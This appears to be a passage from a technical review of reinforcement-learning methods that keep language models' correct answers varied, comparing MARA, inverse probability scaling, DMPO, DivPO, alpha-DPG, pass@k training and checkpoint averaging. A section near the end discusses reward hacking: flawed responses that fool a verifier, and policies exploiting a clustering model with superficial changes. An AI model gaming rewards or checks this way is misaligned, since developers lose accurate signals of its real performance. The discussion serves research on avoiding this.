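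## Keeping several answers alive by changing the reward or the target

Changing the update rule can slow the loss of entropy, but it can't widen a narrow optimum. In the four-answer example, the reference model gives the two right answers probabilities of 0.27 and 0.03, and the KL-regularised optimum keeps their ratio at nine to one for every β. Better optimisation therefore brings the policy closer to that ratio rather than to an even split. The optimum is narrower still if supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the reference model, or if small differences in reward-model scores concentrate probability on one response.

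Some researchers have therefore changed the reward or the target distribution. This is also worth considering when the optimum includes varied answers but training collapses anyway, provided the new objective does more to raise the probability of answers that are disappearing.

### Making good answers equally likely

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It keeps the KL penalty and adjusts the rewards of good responses. The user sets a reward threshold τ, and the anchor z is the response with the highest reference probability among those that reach it. Every response y with a reward of at least τ then gets

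R̄(y) = R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

while the others keep their original reward. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives each good response the weight

π_ref(y) exp(R̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β)

The response's own reference probability has cancelled, so all good responses are equally likely.

In the example, the common right answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The rare right answer gets 1 + β log 9, which is 1.22 at β = 0.1 and 1.0022 at β = 0.001. At either value of β, each answer has about half the probability, and the optimum's entropy is 0.69 nats instead of 0.33.

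In training, the anchor comes from the current batch, and τ can be a fixed value or an upper percentile of the batch's rewards. Once the KL penalty is included, a good response is worth

R(z) + β log π_ref(z) − β log π(y)

Only the last term differs between good responses, so MARA in effect adds a sequence-entropy bonus for those responses alone, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus also applies to wrong answers. But the pull towards equal probabilities is proportional to β. If the common answer is 99 times as likely as the rare one, their values differ by 0.46 at β = 0.1 but by only 0.0046 at β = 0.001, a difference that sampling noise can easily overwhelm.

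The rule also assumes the usual reverse KL. GRPO's standard penalty behaves more like a forward KL. Under that penalty at β = 0.1, the same rewards would give the rare answer 82% of the probability and the common one 12%. GX-Chen and colleagues describe an alternative that would avoid this by changing the reference probability as well as the reward. When all responses in a group are right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also inflates MARA's small bonuses, just as it inflates a KL penalty placed in the reward.

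The main verifiable test was the task of writing either 1 or 2, on which nearly all ordinary runs settled on one number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then tested it on creative questions using a different reward model:

| Training | Held-out reward | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct response types |
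|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other responses as each response's baseline, and MARA used the same kind of algorithm here. MARA's gain is clearest with forward KL. With reverse KL, its increase in distinct response types over RLOO is about the size of the standard error, and its embedding diversity is the lowest in the table. These results are evidence that MARA improves quality and variety of wording, but weaker evidence that it preserves variety in content.

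*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, equalises answers without using reference probabilities. Its method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of each outcome by how often that outcome appears in the group:

scaled reward = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

where p̂(o) is the share of the group with outcome o, and ε limits the scaling of rare outcomes. Suppose a group of eight contains the common right answer five times, the rare one once and wrong answers twice. With no limit from ε, each copy of the common answer gets 1.6 and the rare one gets 8, so each answer earns 8 in total. After subtracting the group's mean of 2, the common answer has an advantage of −0.4 per copy and the rare one has +6. GRPO then standardises these values as usual.

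The target gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In the idealised setting with separate logits, this update is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from that target. With rewards of 0 and 1, the two right answers each end up with probability one half. The correction doesn't depend on β, so it can remain strong even with little or no KL penalty.

It does depend on sampling the rare answer, which is missing from 78% of groups of eight samples when its probability is 0.03. As a result, the average update in the four-answer example initially raises the common answer's logit more than three times as much as the rare one's. The rare answer's logit gets the larger increase only after wrong answers have become less frequent.

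Partial credit can also put most of the target's probability on wrong answers. Suppose a prompt has two right outcomes with a reward of 1.1 each and 100 wrong ones that each get 0.1 for correct formatting. A policy that sampled outcomes in proportion to their rewards would be right only 18% of the time. Negative rewards can't be matched this way, since probabilities can't be negative.

The main language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark with complete lists of valid answers. The recovery rate is the share of the list that a model's samples contain:

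| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL also aims at a reward-based distribution, but did no better than GRPO on two of the three tasks, so a diverse target alone doesn't guarantee coverage. Inverse probability scaling gives large gains that are consistent over five seeds. But the 43.9% recovery rate on causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and ε, while the lowest was 17.6%. With ε = 0.2, recovery was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for 32 and 42.2% for 64, so the settings need testing on each new task. The recovery rate also doesn't measure how often an individual sample is valid.

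Both methods were also tested on generating drug-like molecules, but the results aren't comparable because the baseline algorithm, REINVENT, performed very differently in the two papers. On one task, it needed about 1,400 reward evaluations to find 100 good molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests. In the inverse probability scaling paper, it found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations.

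Lochab and colleagues aim for equal shares by adding a penalty to GRPO, with β = 0, that moves reinforcement towards under-represented correct responses. They report up to 10 points higher pass@64 on AIME 2024 and up to 45% more variety in the equations used, with competitive pass@1. They favour equal shares because these maximise the probability left in the worst case if some right answers become unusable. If the common answer in the example stops working, equal shares leave 50% on the rare one, compared with 10% at the usual optimum.

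### Learning from comparisons within a pool

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of responses, DMPO sets a target share for response i proportional to exp(rᵢ/α). It then computes the policy's share from the average log-probability per token and penalises the squared difference between the two shares.

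The target gives equally rewarded responses equal probability, but it isn't very selective. At α = 1, which is in the recommended range, a right response gets 2.7 times the probability of a wrong one. In a group with four of each, the target leaves 27% of the probability on wrong responses, which the GRPO loss has to counteract.

DMPO has no simple target distribution over whole responses, because its matching loss compares average log-probabilities per token. A loss of zero therefore doesn't imply that the policy samples responses in proportion to exp(r/α), although Li and colleagues state that it does. For two correct responses of 100 and 200 tokens, the loss would be zero if both averaged −0.3 nats per token. Their total log-probabilities would then be −30 and −60, so the shorter response would be e³⁰ times as likely.

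On ten combinatorial optimisation tasks with images, DMPO raised the share of valid solutions from GRPO's 55.7% to 61.9%. Its quality ratio, which compares each solution with one from a heuristic solver and counts invalid solutions as zero, rose from 38.4% to 43.1%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. These results support DMPO as a way to find better solutions, but they don't show that it keeps a wider variety of them. The quality ratio is only an indirect sign of diversity, since a model could score well by repeating one good solution. DMPO's entropy was also lower than GRPO's, which Li and colleagues interpret as confident, structured reasoning.

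Preference training can encourage variety through its choice of pairs. In Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They pair the most unusual high-scoring response, as the chosen one, with the most typical low-scoring response, as the rejected one. A response can count as unusual because it has a low probability under the model, because it uses infrequent words, or because a language model judges it to be unusual. They then train the model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss and β = 0.1.

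For random character descriptions, every validly formatted response scored 1, so the chosen and rejected responses came from the same pool of valid responses. The model learned to avoid names like Astrid only because they were common. Diversity, measured as the share of valid responses with a unique name, city or job, rose by up to 30% over the starting model and 46% over online DPO. Quality was also higher than with online DPO. In a second task, choosing five keywords for a story, diversity rose by up to 75% with similar win rates.

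DivPO is meant to make equally good responses equally likely, but its loss doesn't define that target exactly. If the rare answer is preferred to the common one in every pair of a fixed dataset, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rare answer becomes relatively more likely, even after the two are equally likely. Online training can correct this by drawing new pools of responses, because an answer that becomes common starts to appear as the rejected response. Lanchantin and colleagues found up to 9% more diversity with online than offline DivPO.

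### Keeping the reference model's proportions

Giving the right answers equal probability is a choice that rewarding correctness doesn't require. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) instead explicitly target π_c, the reference model filtered for correct answers. This is the low-β limit of the KL-regularised optimum, which gives the right answers in the example probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

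The weak point of ordinary training near this limit is that losing the rare answer lowers the objective by only about 0.105β. The method of Kruszewski and colleagues, α-DPG, avoids the factor of β by comparing the policy with π_c directly. Each sampled response gets the reward

min( (π_c(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, M )

where M caps very large values. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the type of divergence. Near 0, the method minimises the forward KL, which favours coverage. Near 1, it approaches REINFORCE with the verifier's reward, which favours precision.

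Suppose training has moved the policy to 97% on the common answer, 1% on the rare one and 2% on wrong ones. Without the cap, the rewards are:

| α | Common answer | Rare answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.07 | +9.0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | +2.2 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.26 | −1 |

The rare answer's probability has fallen below its target of 10%, so the answer gets a bonus until its probability returns to 10%. A method aiming for equal shares would keep raising the probability until it reached 50%.

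Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Low values of α gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared, and higher values improved pass@1. α sets the divergence that training minimises, and every value has the same optimum, π_c, if the network can represent it. The trade-off therefore shows that the trained policies didn't reach π_c.

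α-DPG needs an estimate of the reference model's pass rate on every prompt, obtained by sampling from that model. If none of those samples is correct, the target can't be estimated. A simpler method is to collect correct responses from the reference model and fine-tune on them, which Kruszewski and colleagues show is a special case of the forward-KL approach. It will rarely include solutions that the reference model almost never produces.

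### Rewarding at least one success

Another option is to train on pass@k itself. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards a set of k responses if any of them is correct, and calculates each response's advantage by formula instead of drawing many separate sets. If five of eight responses are correct and k = 4, every possible set contains a correct response, so all advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

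*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives gradient estimators for the same objective and extends it to graded rewards by using the best reward among k samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a version whose advantages average to zero, to stabilise training.

For a prompt with success rate p, the gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 8, this factor is 7.5 when p is 0.01 and 0.06 when p is 0.5. Training on pass@k therefore gives hard prompts much more weight than those the model already solves. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that further updates on easy problems lower pass@256.

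However, pass@k training doesn't reward the model for having several right answers to the same prompt, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of being right. On a prompt the model can fully solve, any policy that is always correct is optimal, as with ordinary RLVR at β = 0.

It does favour variety when the model is unsure. Suppose the model can't distinguish two kinds of problem, and answer A is right for 60% of the problems and answer B for the other 40%. Always choosing A gives a pass@1 and a pass@2 of 60%. The best policy for pass@2 chooses A 60% of the time, which raises pass@2 to 76% but lowers pass@1 to 52%.

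Pass@1 can also fall because prompts share parameters. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that after the reweighting, the average gradient for pass@k can oppose the average gradient for pass@1. Improving a few hard prompts may then make the model worse at many easy ones.

In Li and colleagues' tests on the optimisation tasks, two pass@k versions of GRPO found valid solutions 56.0% and 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% for ordinary GRPO. The 62.7% rate is higher than DMPO's, although Li and colleagues report that DMPO did best. The pass@k versions had lower quality ratios, 33.3% and 34.8%, compared with 38.4% for ordinary GRPO. Pass@k training is therefore better suited to tasks where a verifier will pick out one success than to tasks that need consistently good single answers.

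### Averaging two checkpoints

Weight averaging changes neither the reward nor the target. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, average the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint:

w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late

The checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning, and in the main experiments the early one was saved after the first of ten epochs. For Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, continued fine-tuning raised pass@1 but soon lowered pass@k. The averaged model improved on both measures as the late checkpoint was taken from further into training. On MATH500, the averaged model gave 5–7% better results than the final checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among several responses.

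A higher sampling temperature also improved pass@k on GSM8K, but never to the level of the averaged model. Dang and colleagues explain the difference through the spread of success rates across problems. For k = 2, the relationship is exact:

mean pass@2 = 1 − (1 − mean pass@1)² − variance of pass@1 across problems

For the same pass@1, pass@2 is lower when the variance in success rates between problems is higher. Higher temperatures and averaging both reduced this variance, but higher temperatures lowered pass@1, while averaging raised it.

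GRPO also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from either an early or a late checkpoint. This agrees with a theorem by Dang and colleagues that REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges to a policy that keeps the starting model's proportions among equally good answers. A more varied starting model therefore leads to a more varied optimum.

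None of this shows that averaging two RL checkpoints works as well. The layer blending in Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment is closer to that case, and it recovered some coverage without losing accuracy. Averaging is easy to try if both checkpoints are available, but it isn't guaranteed to restore any particular solution.

### Comparing the targets

None of these methods aims at the original optimum for an ordinary positive β. Only α-DPG aims at its low-β limit.

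| Method | What it aims at | Relation to the original optimum | Right answers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPG | Reference model filtered for correctness | Low-β limit | 90% and 10% |
| MARA | Equal probability above a reward threshold | Different distribution | 50% and 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling | Probability proportional to reward | Different distribution | 50% and 50% |
| Lochab and colleagues' penalty | Equal probability for correct responses | Different distribution | 50% and 50% |
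| DMPO | High reward, with similar per-token probabilities for equal rewards | Different, with no simple formula | Not specified |
| DivPO | Unusual good responses over typical poor ones | Different, with no simple formula | More even than before |
| Pass@k training | At least one success in k tries | Different, and the same as ordinary RLVR at β = 0 if every prompt is solvable | Any split |
| Weight averaging | No explicit target | None | Not specified |

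### Rare responses that fool the verifier

A method that raises the probability of rare correct responses also raises the probability of rare responses that the verifier accepts by mistake. Suppose the verifier accepts four solutions, one sound and three flawed, and the reference model gives the sound one a probability of 0.297 and each flawed one 0.001. The flawed solutions make up 1% of accepted responses. Giving all four equal probability raises the flawed solutions' share to 75%.

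*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, points out that the original optimum leaves the mix of accepted responses to each prompt unchanged at every β, so the flawed share would stay at 1%. The same holds for α-DPG's target. The share pooled over prompts can still rise, because training changes how much each prompt contributes. In the paper's environment, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 0.057, so the flawed share has to be checked prompt by prompt.

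DivPO is especially vulnerable to reward-model errors because it looks for unusual responses with high scores, and these are likely to include responses the model has scored wrongly. Inverse probability scaling is safer if it defines outcomes by the final answer, since flawed reasoning that reaches a common answer then gets no extra reward. Lean's checker largely removes the problem for proofs. Elsewhere, it makes sense to read a sample of the responses with the largest bonuses before starting a long run.

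### Long responses

The example treats each answer as a single item, but a language model can write the same solution in many ways. If one method has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, making every string equally likely gives the first method 99% of the total probability. Longer responses have more possible wordings, and a verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts pages of nonsense that end correctly. A uniform distribution over all the strings it accepts would therefore consist mostly of such text.

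With MARA, this could matter from the start of training. If the reference model's responses average 0.37 nats per token, a correct response 1,000 tokens longer than the anchor typically gets a bonus of 370β. That is 0.37 at β = 0.001 and 37 at β = 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for being right. The KL penalty is initially zero, so it does not offset the bonus.

Inverse probability scaling fails in the opposite way. If outcomes are whole responses and all eight in a group differ, each has a frequency of 1/8, so the method multiplies every reward by eight. GRPO's standardisation then cancels this factor.

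In α-DPG, the ratio π_c/π can become tiny. If the policy π gives a correct response a log-probability 50 nats higher than the target π_c does, the reward at α = 0.5 is almost exactly −1, the same as for a wrong response. At α = 0.99 the reward is −0.39, which still distinguishes the correct response from a wrong one, but rare solutions get a much smaller bonus. DMPO avoids extreme values by averaging over tokens, but this leaves it without a clear target.

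For long reasoning, it is therefore safer to group responses by final answer, method or opening before correcting their frequencies. MARA's rule could then use each group's share of reference samples in place of π_ref(y). A clustering model can also make mistakes, and a policy may learn to exploit them by making superficial changes that the clustering model classifies as a new method.

### When equal shares are the wrong choice

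Several answers can be correct without being equally useful. The reference model may assign a higher probability to one proof because it is clearer, or to one programming language because it writes that language more reliably. Giving all correct answers equal probability discards this information.

*MaD-RL* (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by training models towards chosen mixtures of natural or programming languages. Ordinary RLVR started from a nearly even mixture and drifted towards Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on programming problems. Every MaD-RL run with an even target stayed closer to that target than the best RLVR run did. But across the three datasets, median pass@1 was 1.2 to 8.5 points lower than with RLVR. In programming, it was 31.7% to 35.2%, compared with 37.9% for RLVR, because the targets moved probability away from the languages the model knew best.

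The same experiments suggest that forward KL may not always be the best choice for preserving variety. It matched the target best when matching was the only task, but when the model also had to be correct, reverse KL came closest in five of six combinations of dataset and target.

Filtering the reference model is the more conservative choice when the model's preferences are sensible or the verifier is unreliable. Equal shares make more sense for tasks like HypoSpace, where the answers can be counted, the verifier is reliable and the aim is to find every answer. If users will see only one response, a loss of several points in pass@1 is hard to justify unless giving different users different responses matters in itself.
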